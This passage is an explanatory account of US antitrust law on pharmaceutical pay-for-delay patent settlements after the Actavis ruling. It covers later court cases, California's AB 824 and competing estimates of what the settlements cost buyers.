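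Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, read the earlier cases differently from Breyer. He wrote that the companies in Singer had combined their patents to shut out Japanese competitors, which no single patent allowed them to do. The other settlements the Court had condemned also went beyond the patents involved, for instance by fixing prices across an industry. Roberts added that in the 123 years since Congress passed the Sherman Act, the Court had never subjected a patent settlement to antitrust scrutiny merely because the patent might be invalid.

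Roberts also objected to treating uncertainty as a harm, because a patent is either valid or invalid even if nobody knows which until a court rules. He imagined a brand that tires of litigation and pays its first challenger a large sum. A second challenger then sues, and the Supreme Court unanimously upholds the patent. Under the majority's reasoning, the first settlement would still be illegal, even though it only kept out a product that the brand had the right to exclude.

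In his view, the size of the payment proves little, because a brand might be 95% sure of its patent and still pay heavily to remove the remaining risk. To find out why it paid, a court would need to see the advice the brand's lawyers gave it, which is usually confidential. The brand would also want to defend itself by proving its patent was valid. The court would then have to either hold the patent trial after all or deny the brand its most obvious defence.

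The majority's reasoning might apply to much more than cash payments. A settlement that allows early entry without a payment also removes the chance that a court will strike down the patent. So does a licence that lets a competitor sell the product at a fixed price, a type of licence the Court had allowed since 1926.

Roberts warned that companies would have little reason to settle if they then had to defend the patent in an antitrust case. He also warned that generic companies might bring fewer challenges. They had won 82 cases and lost 89 over the previous decade, according to a study he cited, and he argued that the possibility of a cash settlement made them more willing to take that risk.

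### How well each side answers the other

Much of the disagreement is about whether a patent gives its owner a right to exclude rivals, as Roberts believed, or only a right to try to exclude them through the courts, as Shapiro argued.

The scope test has a serious weakness because it treats the patent as valid, even though the settlement removes the opponent who was trying to prove it invalid. A patent with a 5% chance of surviving a trial protects the deal as well as one with a 95% chance. Roberts said that patent law should determine validity, but his rule would let the companies pay to avoid the only case in which a court was about to decide that question.

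He expected other companies to challenge the patent after the first challenger settled. Several companies often file on the first day, and in 2005 the average was 11 per drug. That weakens Breyer's claim that a brand can protect itself by paying the first challenger, because paying 11 companies would be expensive. But some drugs have few early challengers, and Solvay settled with everyone who had filed at the start.

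Breyer didn't directly address the example of the patent that a court later upholds. One possible answer is that antitrust law should judge a deal by what the companies knew when they signed it. If brands pay to end 100 lawsuits and would have lost half of them, buyers lose competition in about 50 markets, even though nobody can say which ones. This is a good reason to prohibit the payments, but a weaker reason to award damages to buyers in a particular case, since they might have had to pay the brand's price anyway.

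Roberts was right that a settlement without a payment also removes some risk of competition. Breyer pointed out that early entry brings buyers some benefit, but the AndroGel deal also brought that benefit, because it let generics in 65 months early. The bargaining model provides a better reason to treat settlements with and without payments differently, which is that a payment can lead the generic to accept a later entry date than it otherwise would.

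The FTC's count for fiscal 2021 shows that companies have kept settling, despite warnings that they would stop. The effect on new patent challenges is harder to judge, because nobody can count the challenges that companies decided not to bring. But a challenge helps buyers only if it leads to earlier competition, and one that a company brings in the hope of being paid to stay out of the market does not.

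### How the AndroGel case ended

In a brief order, *Federal Trade Commission v. Watson Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the dismissal and sent the case back to Judge Thomas Thrash, who had also handled the original patent lawsuit. Solvay, Par and Paddock tried a new defence, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan. They argued that the law protects people who petition the government, including its courts, and that a judge had approved the end of the patent case against Paddock. Sodikoff, Calder and Maas (2017) report that Thrash held that this protection doesn't cover such settlements.

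In June 2018, Thrash ruled that the FTC had enough evidence for a trial. Some of it suggested that the companies had agreed on the amount of the payment to Par and Paddock before working out what services those two would provide. Paddock was unable to manufacture AndroGel for most of its time as the supposed backup supplier, and Solvay had no right to cancel the contract for that reason.

Thrash then faced the choice that Roberts had predicted, and he barred the companies from arguing that Solvay would have won the patent lawsuit. They could still present evidence of what Solvay had believed about its patent in 2006. Thrash pointed out that he would have decided that case himself, and that nobody could say how he would have ruled. He also doubted that many reverse payments could pass the Supreme Court's test, because almost every settlement is meant to avoid some risk of competition.

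Unlike the FTC, the drug wholesalers and pharmacies that had also sued had to show that the settlement delayed the generics and so raised the prices they paid. Thrash let them argue that, without the payments, the companies would have settled on an earlier entry date. Their experts put Solvay's chance of winning the patent case at 20%, 33% and at most 48.8%, while Solvay's executives had planned the Actavis deal around a 50% chance. The experts' estimates of when generics would have arrived ranged from January 2008 to October 2010. All the dates were well before 2015, but the spread of almost three years shows how much a damages claim depends on assumptions about the patent.

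The pharmacies also sought damages for buying a newer, stronger version of AndroGel. They argued that the delay had given Solvay time to move patients to it before generics of the original arrived. Thrash rejected this claim because the newer version was a different product, which patients still preferred after cheaper generics of the original were available. A&O Shearman's *Georgia District Court Denies Class Certification To Plaintiffs Alleging Conspiracy To Delay* (2018) reported that in July 2018 he also refused to let the direct purchasers sue together as a class.

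The FTC's case never reached trial. In February 2019 the FTC settled with Teva, which by then owned Actavis's generic business. AbbVie, which had taken over Solvay's business, settled shortly before the March 4 trial date. The FTC had given up any claim for damages when it took the case to the Supreme Court, so it obtained only limits on future deals. For ten years, AbbVie may not combine certain patent settlements with side deals that pay the generic company, or with promises not to sell an authorized generic. The FTC order still allows AbbVie to pay a challenger up to $7 million for saved litigation costs.

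## How courts have applied the ruling since 2013

Justice Breyer left trial judges to work out how a plaintiff shows that a reverse payment is large and unjustified. Many of the settlements examined since 2013 contain no plain cash payment for delay, so judges have first had to decide what else counts as a reverse payment.

A private plaintiff usually has to overcome two challenges before a jury hears the case. The defendants can first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. If the judge lets the case continue, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, a stage called discovery. The defendants can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find against them.

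### Promises not to sell an authorized generic

The leading ruling on payments other than cash is the Third Circuit's *King Drug Company of Florence, Inc. v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2015). It concerned Lamictal, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Teva was the first generic drug maker to challenge the patent on Lamictal. In January 2005 the judge in the patent case ruled that the patent's main claim was invalid, and the companies settled the next month, before he ruled on the remaining claims.

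Teva could start selling chewable tablets 37 months before the patent expired, but that market was worth only about $50 million a year, compared with about $2 billion for ordinary tablets. Teva agreed not to sell ordinary tablets until July 21, 2008, one day before the patent expired, provided that GSK obtained a six-month extension for testing the drug in children. GSK promised not to sell an authorized generic until January 2009, so Teva would have the generic tablet market to itself for about six months.

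The buyers who sued gave a reason why Teva settled even though it was winning. Under the rules that applied to Teva's application, a final court victory would have started its 180-day exclusivity, and the FDA had not yet approved its tablets. Teva could have lost much of that period before it was allowed to sell them.

The trial court dismissed the buyers' lawsuit twice, reasoning that a "payment" meant money. The Third Circuit reversed. Once a generic arrives, a brand would normally want to sell its own generic version to keep some of the sales. If it promises not to, it gives up profit to the challenger. Teva had written, in a separate lawsuit against GSK, that the promise helped induce it to drop the patent fight.

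GSK and Teva replied that patent law expressly allows a patent owner to grant exclusive licences. The judges answered that the right to license does not include a right to use a licence to buy off a challenger. The Supreme Court had let the FTC's case go ahead even though Solvay had also licensed its challengers to enter the market early.

The value of a brand's promise not to launch an authorized generic depends on how much revenue that generic would have taken from the challenger. An FTC study cited by the Third Circuit found that competition from an authorized generic cuts the first challenger's revenue by 40% to 52% on average. Wholesale generic prices average 80% of the brand's earlier price when the first challenger is the only generic seller, and 70% when it faces an authorized generic.

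Suppose a brand sells $1 billion of a drug a year, or about $500 million in 180 days, and generics capture 80% of that volume. At the brand's old price, those sales would be worth $400 million. Assume also that the challenger would keep 60% of the generic sales if the brand launched an authorized generic.

| Over 180 days ($ million) | Without an authorized generic | With an authorized generic |
|---|---|---|
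| First challenger's sales | 320 | 168 |
| Brand's authorized generic sales | 0 | 112 |
| Buyers' spending on generics | 320 | 280 |

The promise is worth $152 million in sales to the challenger. Of that, $112 million would otherwise have gone to the brand, and $40 million comes from buyers, who pay a higher price because only one company sells the generic. Production costs would reduce the companies' gains somewhat. Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues proposed measuring the payment by what the brand gives up, which is still around $100 million here. Buyers pay more even after the generic arrives, whereas a cash payment would cost them money only through the delay.

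The sums in the Lamictal case were probably larger. Generic versions of the drug brought in about $671 million in 2008, according to a group of states that supported the buyers. The FTC estimated that GSK's promise was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Teva, using a comparison with the antidepressant Paxil, which had similar sales.

A promise not to sell an authorized generic is a payment only if the brand would otherwise have sold one. GSK seems to have wanted to compete with Teva's product. Just before Teva launched, GSK offered Lamictal to pharmacies and other large buyers at a generic price, and Teva went to court to stop it.

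Companies can also combine several kinds of payment. Orrick's *Antitrust and Life Science Alert* describes the 2012 settlement over the pain patch Lidoderm. Endo promised not to launch an authorized generic for up to seven and a half months, and gave the generic maker Watson's wholesale business free patches worth up to about $240 million. Watson agreed to wait until September 2013 to launch its generic and to pay Endo a 25% royalty on its gross profit until a second generic arrived. A court valuing the deal would have to subtract that royalty from what Endo gave.

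### Royalties and volume limits

A brand-name drug maker may have good reason to keep its own generic off the market even if it never promises to do so. Takeda, which sold the constipation drug Amitiza, settled with the generic maker Par in 2014. Par agreed not to sell its generic until January 2021, and Takeda expressly kept the right to launch an authorized generic. Katten's *$885M IBS Drug Verdict Tests Pay-for-Delay Limits* explains that the settlement's royalty terms made that right unattractive. Par would pay Takeda 50% of its gross profit while Par was the only generic seller, 15% if one more generic arrived, and nothing if two or more did.

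Suppose Par would make a gross profit of $200 million a year as the only generic seller, and Takeda would receive $100 million of it. If Takeda launched its own generic, prices would fall. Suppose each company then made $80 million. Takeda would keep its own $80 million but receive only $12 million from Par, for a total of $92 million, which is less than the $100 million it would receive by staying out. With a fixed royalty of 50%, Takeda would make $120 million by launching, so in this example the falling rate keeps it out.

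A falling royalty can have an innocent purpose, because a generic company's margin shrinks as more sellers enter the market. MLex's *Takeda must face US Amitiza antitrust case, judge rules* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Myong Joun acknowledged that the buyers' circumstantial evidence of an unspoken promise might be flimsy, but left the question to a jury. In May 2026 the jury found that Takeda had implicitly promised not to launch, and that the profit split and falling royalty amounted to a large, unjustified payment.

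Under a volume limit, the brand-name company lets a generic company enter early but caps how much it can sell. Suppose patients use a million capsules a year at $100 each, and a licence lets one generic company sell 100,000 of them. The generic company has little reason to cut its price much, because it can't sell more than its quota. At $90 a capsule, it takes in $9 million. If open competition pushed the price down to $20, it would have to sell 450,000 capsules to take in as much.

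Buyers of the cancer drug Revlimid allege that Celgene's settlements worked this way. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed an earlier complaint in June 2024. Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which cites that ruling in an unrelated case, describes the complaint as alleging one monopolization scheme made up of reverse payments, patent fraud, sham lawsuits and a refusal to deal. The buyers filed amended complaints, and on September 29, 2026 the court let the parts it considered go ahead.

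Relying partly on the Lamictal ruling, the court accepted that the higher price a generic company earns on each unit can count as payment. It also considered whether the high prices would last, since Celgene could have launched an authorized generic or another company could have charged less. The judge was taking the buyers' allegations as true, so the buyers have yet to prove the scheme. The small fall in Revlimid's price after generics arrived fits their account but doesn't show why the companies agreed to the limits.

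### Paying for goods and services

A brand may also pay the challenger for goods or services when they settle, which *Actavis* allows if the price is fair. The Second Circuit's *In re Bystolic Antitrust Litigation* (2024) made it harder for buyers to sue over such deals.

Forest Laboratories sold Bystolic, a drug for high blood pressure. Seven generic companies challenged its patent on the first day they could, so all seven qualified to share the 180-day exclusivity. Forest settled with each of them in 2012 and 2013, and they agreed to wait until September 2021, three months before the patent expired, to sell their versions. Forest also agreed to cover their legal costs, with sums or caps between $200,000 and $2 million. It signed separate contracts to pay the companies for things such as drug ingredients and product development.

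The buyers pointed to emails in which Forest's lawyers called these contracts "side deals" and to a later merger agreement that listed them as material, a category that included contracts with payments above $15 million. The court noted that the category also included contracts with reporting duties, which these had because federal law required the companies to file them with the antitrust agencies.

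The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. It held that a buyer's complaint must allege facts that make it plausible that a payment was both large and unjustified. For a side deal, those facts must suggest that the brand used the contract as a pretext rather than paying fair value. The judges worried that a looser rule would discourage settlements, because an accused company rarely settles without getting something in return.

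This is a demanding rule to apply before discovery. In Actavis, the Supreme Court left defendants to show a legitimate explanation during the antitrust case. Buyers often can't tell what a service was worth until they see the companies' internal documents. But in the Bystolic case, the judges could read the contracts themselves. The FTC supported the buyers on appeal, though it had investigated the settlements and decided not to sue.

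In the simple bargaining model, companies that settled without a payment would have agreed to such a late entry date only if they gave the brand about a 97% chance of winning. But the seven generic companies may have accepted the date to avoid the cost of litigation. Each had little to gain from funding its own challenge, because they had to share the exclusivity and each settlement let its generic in early if any of the other six entered first.

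### Harm and justification: the Opana ER case

The FTC's case against Impax Laboratories shows how a court judges a settlement after hearing the evidence. It was the first FTC pay-for-delay case after Actavis to reach a decision, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fifth Circuit Upholds FTC's Impax Decision*.

Endo sold Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, and Impax was the first generic challenger. The American Antitrust Institute's *Fifth Circuit Sides with FTC, AAI in Preserving Supreme Court's Actavis Ruling* recounts that they settled in 2010, shortly after Impax received preliminary FDA approval and just before the 30-month stay ended. Impax agreed to stay off the market until January 2013.

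Endo was planning to replace Opana ER with a version that was harder to crush and therefore harder to abuse. If patients moved to it before 2013, Impax would have a licence to copy a drug that few people still used. Endo made two promises that protected Impax in either case:

- If Endo kept selling the old version, it would not launch an authorized generic during Impax's 180 days. Endpoints News' *Fifth Circuit sides with FTC in major pay-for-delay settlement case* reports that this raised Impax's projected profits by $24.5 million.
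- If the new version reduced sales of the old one, Endo would pay Impax credits to make up for the smaller market. These came to $102 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Notches Win in Fifth Circuit Reverse Payment Patent Settlement Case*.

The two sums should not simply be added, because a promise not to compete with Impax in the old market is worth little once patients have left it.

Harris, Murphy and colleagues thought a fear like Impax's could make a payment necessary, and the credits insured Impax against the loss it feared. Buyers had no such protection, even though the switch that triggered Endo's payment also reduced how much they could save when the generic arrived.

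An administrative law judge at the FTC first ruled for Impax, finding that the settlement helped competition overall because it let Impax enter the market before Endo's patent expired. The five-member Commission unanimously reversed him, holding that a benefit can justify a restraint only if the two are directly linked. Impax's licence to enter early might help buyers, but the companies had to explain why Endo also needed to pay Impax.

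In 2021 the Fifth Circuit upheld the Commission's decision. According to Baker Botts, the court found that the payments had replaced "the possibility of competition with the certainty of none". Neither saved legal costs nor services to Endo could explain the payments. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Commission's findings, so it did not have to reweigh all the evidence, according to Justia's *Impax Laboratories, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

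The court found that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit as the licence, so it didn't need to decide whether the licence had helped competition. Because a payment would normally be expected to delay entry, the court reasoned that Endo and Impax could have agreed on an earlier date without one. Settling companies most often defend their agreements by pointing to early entry. The court's reasoning weakens that defence, because a settlement without a payment would allow even earlier entry.

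Even if Endo had refused any earlier entry date, the companies would have litigated, and buyers would have kept the chance of an early Impax victory. Endo might have refused if Impax was much too optimistic about its chances in court.

After the settlement, Endo acquired more patents and used them to keep other generics out, while Impax's licence let it go on selling. Impax also argued, therefore, that the settlement had given buyers a generic they might not otherwise have had. The court held that it must judge an agreement by its effect on competition at the time the companies made it. That holding is also a partial answer to Chief Justice Roberts's example of a patent that a court later upholds.

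### What private buyers must prove about delay

The FTC did not have to show when Impax would have entered without the payment. It wanted an order against similar future deals, so it only had to prove that the settlement was an unreasonable restraint. Private buyers seeking damages, like those in the AndroGel case, must prove that date. Katten explains that they can argue either that the challenger would have won the patent case and launched, or that the companies would have settled on an earlier date without a payment.

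In December 2014, a Boston jury rejected drug buyers' pay-for-delay claim over the heartburn drug Nexium. The jurors found that AstraZeneca had market power and had made a large, unjustified payment to the generic maker Ranbaxy, but that AstraZeneca would not have agreed to an earlier generic launch if it had paid nothing. The buyers recovered nothing, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 2016. Ranbaxy's manufacturing problems had made the buyers' case harder to prove, because a company without final FDA approval could not have launched even with AstraZeneca's permission.

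A patent can also mean that the payment did not cause the loss. The settlement over the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL was unusual because the generic company continued its patent challenge and could enter the market immediately if it won its appeal. GSK, which sold the drug, argued that *Actavis* did not apply to such a deal. The trial judge in *In re Wellbutrin XL Antitrust Litigation* (2015) refused to adopt an automatic exemption, which companies could have used to shield other reverse payments, but she ruled for GSK.

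The Third Circuit upheld her decision in 2017. The buyers said the generic would have launched sooner without the settlement, but an earlier launch would have been illegal if another company's patent was valid and the generic infringed it. In that case, the patent would have kept the buyers from getting the lower price, whatever GSK had paid. The buyers had to show that the generic's maker could have launched lawfully, either by winning the patent dispute or by obtaining a licence, and the court found their evidence too weak.

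A buyer who relies on the challenger winning must show that it probably would have won. This is a higher standard than the one the FTC faces, because Breyer treated preventing even a small risk of competition as a harm. If the challenger had a 20% chance, the brand could have broken the law and still owe nothing on that theory. The other route, arguing that the companies would have settled without a payment, may help such buyers. In the ten-year example, a challenger with a 20% chance could expect that settlement to let it in two years early. The buyers would still have to persuade a jury that the companies would have signed it.

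Some plaintiffs fail even earlier. In 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit accusing Pfizer and Ranbaxy of delaying a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. The plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring the claim, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor Pay-To-Delay Case* reported.

The Amitiza buyers succeeded, though others had failed. Their evidence included expert testimony on the patents' validity, so the jury heard some of the patent dispute that the FTC can usually avoid. The jury decided that a generic would have launched in April 2018, which was 33 months before the agreed date and one of the dates the buyers' experts had modelled.

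The jury awarded wholesalers $475 million, retailers $347 million and health plans $63 million, about $885 million in all. Federal law triples the first two amounts, bringing the total to around $2.5 billion. It was the first time private plaintiffs had won a reverse-payment trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Takeda Antitrust Verdict Seen as Big Win in Generic-Drug Fight* (2026).

Takeda (2026) responded that the settlement had let Par enter the market more than six years before the patents expired, and 17 months before the FDA approved Par's own application. Par could enter before that approval because the settlement let it sell an authorized generic. The approval date complicates the buyers' case, since a launch in April 2018 would presumably have required similar help from Takeda. But Takeda gave that help in 2021, and could have given it sooner under a settlement without a payment.

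Takeda said it would appeal. It has also argued that rebates and Medicare subsidies should reduce what it owes the health plans (Law360, *Takeda Says Rebates, Subsidies Cut $885M IBS Drug Verdict*). The trial court has refused to break up one of the groups of buyers that sued together (Law360, *Takeda Can't Decertify Amitiza Class After $885M Jury Loss*).

Before the Amitiza verdict, the defendants had won the largest private trial. In June 2023 a San Francisco jury cleared Gilead and Teva of delaying generic versions of the HIV drugs Truvada and Atripla, in a case where buyers sought billions of dollars. The jury did not accept that the settlement contained a reverse payment, so it did not reach the question of when generics would otherwise have arrived.

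The FTC obtained its largest recovery without a trial. It had accused Cephalon of paying four generic companies to delay their versions of the sleep-disorder drug Provigil until 2012. In 2015 Teva, which had bought Cephalon, agreed to make $1.2 billion available to compensate buyers. The FTC would find it much harder to obtain such a sum now. Katten notes that in 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited the agency's power to seek money, and that the FTC might have to prove more about delay if Congress restored that power.

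### Early entry without a payment

Courts still let a brand-name drug maker and a generic challenger settle by agreeing on a date for the generic to enter the market. In the Lamictal case, the Third Circuit was concerned that adding a payment can lead the generic maker to accept a later date.

Companies can settle patent disputes in several countries at once, which makes it harder to identify a payment. AbbVie, the maker of the arthritis drug Humira, reached settlements that let rivals sell biosimilars in Europe from October 2018 but not in the US until 2023. Buyers argued that the European licences were a payment for staying out of the more profitable American market.

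The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2022. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that AbbVie could lawfully have agreed to either entry date on its own, and that settling both disputes did not turn early entry in Europe into a reverse payment. The patents on the two continents were different, so different dates were unsurprising. Easterbrook wrote that a payment could be unlawful if it exceeded any reasonable estimate of litigation costs and was best understood as a share of the profits from dividing a market. The Second Circuit later quoted this passage.

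The Humira ruling may leave a gap, because a licence in one market can be worth as much to a rival as cash, and the Lamictal court treated the form of a payment as unimportant. If AbbVie had held European patents strong enough to keep its rivals out until 2025, letting them in seven years early would have cost it substantial revenue, and it might have done so to buy delay in the US. But AbbVie's main European patent protection ended in October 2018, so it probably gave up much less. A court could tell these cases apart by comparing the entry date in each market with the strength of the patents there, but it would have to examine the patents.

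Some settlements let a generic company enter early if another generic does, and these clauses are also hard to judge. The Second Circuit saw them as increasing competition, because one early launch opens the market to every company that has settled. But they can also discourage that first launch. A later challenger that pays for a patent trial and wins will immediately face all the companies that settled, so it has less to gain.

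### California's law and the federal bills

California tried to make these cases easier to win with AB 824, a law that took effect in January 2020. The law presumes that a settlement harms competition if the generic company receives anything of value and agrees to limit or postpone its product. A brand-name company's promise not to sell an authorized generic counts as something of value. The companies can defend themselves by showing that the payment was fair compensation for other goods or services, or that the agreement's benefits to competition outweigh its harm.

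The law adopts the kind of presumption that the Supreme Court rejected in Actavis. It would help buyers in a case like Bystolic, because Forest would have had to prove that its side deals were fair. A settlement can still give the generic an earlier entry date, and the brand can pay a limited amount for saved litigation costs. Violators face penalties of up to $20 million or three times the value they received, whichever is greater.

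The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic manufacturers, challenged the law in two lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit rejected the first in 2020 for lack of standing. In the second, a federal judge temporarily blocked the law in December 2021 because it was likely to regulate agreements made entirely outside California, and the US Constitution limits states' power to do that. Two months later he narrowed his order so that California could enforce the law against settlements negotiated, completed or signed in the state. Drug companies can often choose where to take these steps, so they may be able to avoid the law easily.

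Congress could set the same rule nationwide. The proposed Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act would let the FTC presume that a settlement is illegal if the challenger receives anything of value and agrees to limit its research, manufacturing or sales. The companies would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut the presumption, a higher standard than civil defendants usually have to meet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version in 2023, but that Congress ended without passing it.

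## What the settlements cost and how that was measured

In the Amitiza trial, the jury had to decide when a generic would have launched if Takeda had not paid for delay. Researchers who estimate the cost of reverse payments across the drug industry have to answer the same question for dozens of drugs. They have to infer these launch dates, and their answers differ by several years, which is one reason their cost estimates range from about $3 billion to $37 billion a year.

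### The FTC's 2010 estimate

The best-known estimate of the settlements' cost is $3.5 billion a year. It comes from the FTC staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), which covers the 218 final settlements that brand and generic drug companies filed between January 2004 and September 2009. In 66 of them, the generic company accepted a restriction on its entry and received some form of compensation.

The staff measured the time from the signing of each settlement to the date when the generic could enter. If a drug had several settlements, they used only the one with the earliest entry date. They gave more weight to drugs with higher sales. On average, generics that received compensation waited nearly 17 months longer than those that did not.

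To turn this delay into a yearly cost, the staff estimated how much brand spending the payment deals would affect:

| Step | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of brand drugs facing a patent challenge | | $90 billion |
| Share of those drugs that settle each year | 15% | $13.5 billion |
| Share of settlements with both payment and delay | 24% | $3.2 billion |
| Saving once generics are established | 77% | $2.5 billion |
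| Added delay | 1.42 years | $3.5 billion |

The 77% saving assumes that, about a year after generics arrive, they fill 90% of prescriptions at 85% below the brand's earlier price.

The staff's estimates ranged from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion when they varied the settlement rate and the delay together. Varying one at a time shows that the delay matters more. With everything else fixed, the estimate is $1.2 billion for half a year of added delay and $6.2 billion for two and a half years. Varying the settlement rate across the staff's range of 7% to 18% moves the estimate only from $1.7 billion to $4.3 billion.

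The delay is also hard to measure because a generic's wait depends partly on how long the patent has left. If two brands settle without a payment and each lets the generic in halfway through the remaining term, the generic waits four years when the patent has eight left, but only two when it has four. The FTC staff checked that drugs with and without payments had similar sales, but they reported no adjustment for the patents' remaining life or strength, so the 17-month estimate could be too high or too low. In the bargaining model, brands pay most to protect weak patents, whose challengers would otherwise have obtained early entry dates. If that happened in practice, the payments added more than 17 months.

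Lawyers criticised the study as soon as it appeared. The law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) called it a political document and part of an effort to get from Congress a ban that the FTC had failed to win in court. The study did ask Congress for legislation, but the FTC's motive doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. The study also gave no data on individual settlements, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

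Sunstein, another law firm, objected in *Pay for Delay Settlements* to the FTC's description of a settlement with the first challenger as a "cork in the bottle" that holds back every later generic. The firm argued that the brand could still assert its patents against other generics, as one would expect when a patent protects a drug. The FTC staff counted delay up to the agreed entry date, so if another generic wins its own case and enters sooner, the payment costs buyers less than the staff assumed.

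### What investors expected

Share prices provide evidence of delay that doesn't depend on comparing entry dates. Before a settlement, a brand's share price reflects what investors expect from the lawsuit. In the ten-year example, a settlement without a payment leaves the brand's drug worth the same $700 million, while paying $200 million for ten years of delay raises its value to $800 million. An unexpected rise in the share price after a settlement suggests that investors expect generic competition later than the lawsuit would have brought it on average.

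Economists test for such a rise with an event study. They predict how a company's share price would have moved with the market on the day of an announcement, then measure how far the actual price differed from that prediction. Keith Drake, Martha Starr and Thomas McGuire applied this method to drug patent settlements in a 2014 working paper. They compared settlements with and without an indication of a reverse payment, and found that brand-name companies' share prices rose after settlements with such an indication.

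In *Using Stock Price Movements to Estimate the Harm from Collusive Drug Patent Litigation Settlements*, Drake and McGuire (2024) studied 64 settlements from 2014 to 2023. The announcements did not describe explicit payments, so the economists looked for terms that might transfer value to the generic manufacturer, and for information that emerged later. They classified 17 settlements as potentially collusive. Brand companies' share prices rose by about 3.5% on average after these settlements and did not change significantly after the other 47. For a company worth $20 billion, a 3.5% rise is $700 million, far more than the company could save in legal costs by settling.

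Drake and McGuire estimate that the 17 settlements raised US drug spending by $3.1 billion to $3.2 billion a year, or more than $1.8 billion per settlement over the decade. They did not have every settlement, so they scaled this up to about $12 billion a year for the industry. In another version of the paper, they flagged 16 settlements and estimated nearly the same cost for them, but put the industry total at about $7 billion. The sample estimate is therefore more dependable than the industry estimate.

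The main objection to this method is that a settlement also removes risk. Investors may pay more for a company whose future profits are more certain, even if those profits are no higher on average. But settlements without a payment also remove risk, and share prices don't rise after them. Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm, replied that supporters of the method had assumed, without checking, that settlements with and without a payment carried similar risks. A brand that depends heavily on one drug might be more willing to pay and might also gain more from certainty. Still, investors who own shares in many companies should care little about the risk of a single lawsuit, so risk seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in share price changes.

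Buyers tried to use share prices as evidence in the Nexium trial, but Judge Young kept this evidence from the jury, calling the decision "the closest judgment call the Court made". The conference paper *Stock Price Movements as Evidence for Anticompetitive Effects* (2016) later presented the evidence, which showed that the market value of AstraZeneca and Ranbaxy rose on the day they announced their settlement. An average over many settlements is stronger evidence, because one day's movement in two companies' shares could have other causes.

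### How settlements changed generic entry

In *Are Settlements in Patent Litigation Collusive?* (2016), Helland and Seabury studied whether settlements cancel the benefits of patent challenges. They could not simply compare challenges that settled with those that didn't, because companies choose which cases to settle. About 26% of challenged drugs in the largest fifth of drug markets had a settlement, compared with 4% in the smallest fifth. Generic companies are also more eager to enter large markets.

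To get around this, Helland and Seabury looked for something that made settlements more likely but had no other connection to a drug's sales, and they used the disagreement between the appeals courts. Once the Second and Eleventh Circuits shielded most settlements from antitrust claims, brands headquartered there could settle with less legal risk than brands elsewhere. The two economists combined this with a measure of patent strength, based on how often later patents cited a drug's patents. Their price data came from insurance claims between 1998 and 2008, covering more than 20 million people.

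Patent challenges that did not settle raised the probability of generic entry by 68 percentage points. Those that settled raised it by 8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference lasted about three years and had largely disappeared by the fourth.

Helland and Seabury estimated that settling a challenge costs consumers $835 million over five years. Drug companies gain $308 million of this as extra profit. The other $527 million is the value lost because some patients go without a drug they would have bought at the generic price. The second amount is less certain because it relies on an estimate that generic entry more than quadruples the number of prescriptions, and other researchers found little increase after patents expired.

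The study's main weakness is that Helland and Seabury often did not know the terms of a settlement. Their results cover settlements with and without payments, so they can't show how much delay the payments caused. The results also depend on the statistical model. When Helland and Seabury compared each drug only with itself over time, the effect of settlements on whether any generic entered the market was no longer statistically significant, though the estimated number of generic makers still fell.

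Helland and Seabury also tested the argument that settlements help pay for new drugs. Brand-name companies in the two regions increased their research spending slightly after the rulings. Assuming that ending settlements would cut research by 0.09%, they calculated that less than one new drug would be lost over 25 years. On that basis, ending settlements would benefit society unless a new drug was worth at least $35 billion.

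The 0.09% seems to be the effect for each patent a company holds. For a typical company with nine patents, the paper reports about $1.85 million in extra research, or 0.8% of its $232 million budget. That would mean about five fewer drugs and a break-even value of around $4 billion per drug. Using a stronger response taken from research on vaccines, Helland and Seabury got 28 fewer drugs and a break-even value of $750 million, which they considered close to a typical drug's value. These calculations assume an end to all settlements, but a ban on payments alone would reduce brands' profits less and so have a smaller effect on research.

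### Why the cost estimates differ

The highest estimates come from law professor Robin Feldman's *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"* (2022), which tried to replace the FTC's broad averages with data on actual drugs. Feldman identified 40 drugs with pay-for-delay settlements and had suitable data for 12. She used claims from one million Medicare patients to compare what buyers paid for each brand during the delay with what they would have paid if generics had been available.

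Feldman counted the delay from two starting points. One was the end of the 30-month stay, when the FDA could first have approved the generic. The other was the expiry of the drug's main patent and its FDA exclusivities, with adjustments for three drugs. In that version she counted only 73% of the cost, because generics had won 73% of the patent cases that courts decided between 1992 and 2002. For each starting point, she tried three lengths of delay. She then scaled the results up to the US population and to an estimated 138 drugs with such settlements between 2006 and 2017.

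| Length of delay ($ billion a year) | From end of 30-month stay | From expiry of main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's own | 37.1 | 17.1 |
| Average of the 12 drugs | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| The FTC's 17 months | 9.7 | 6.2 |

Measured from the end of the stay, the average delay in generic entry for the 12 drugs was 4.2 years, three times the FTC's figure. This method overstates the effect of the payments. For Provigil, it gives a delay of six and a half years, from September 2005 to April 2012, but without a payment the companies might have agreed on a date between those two, or Cephalon might have won its patent case. The FTC staff avoided this problem by comparing settlements that included payments with settlements that didn't.

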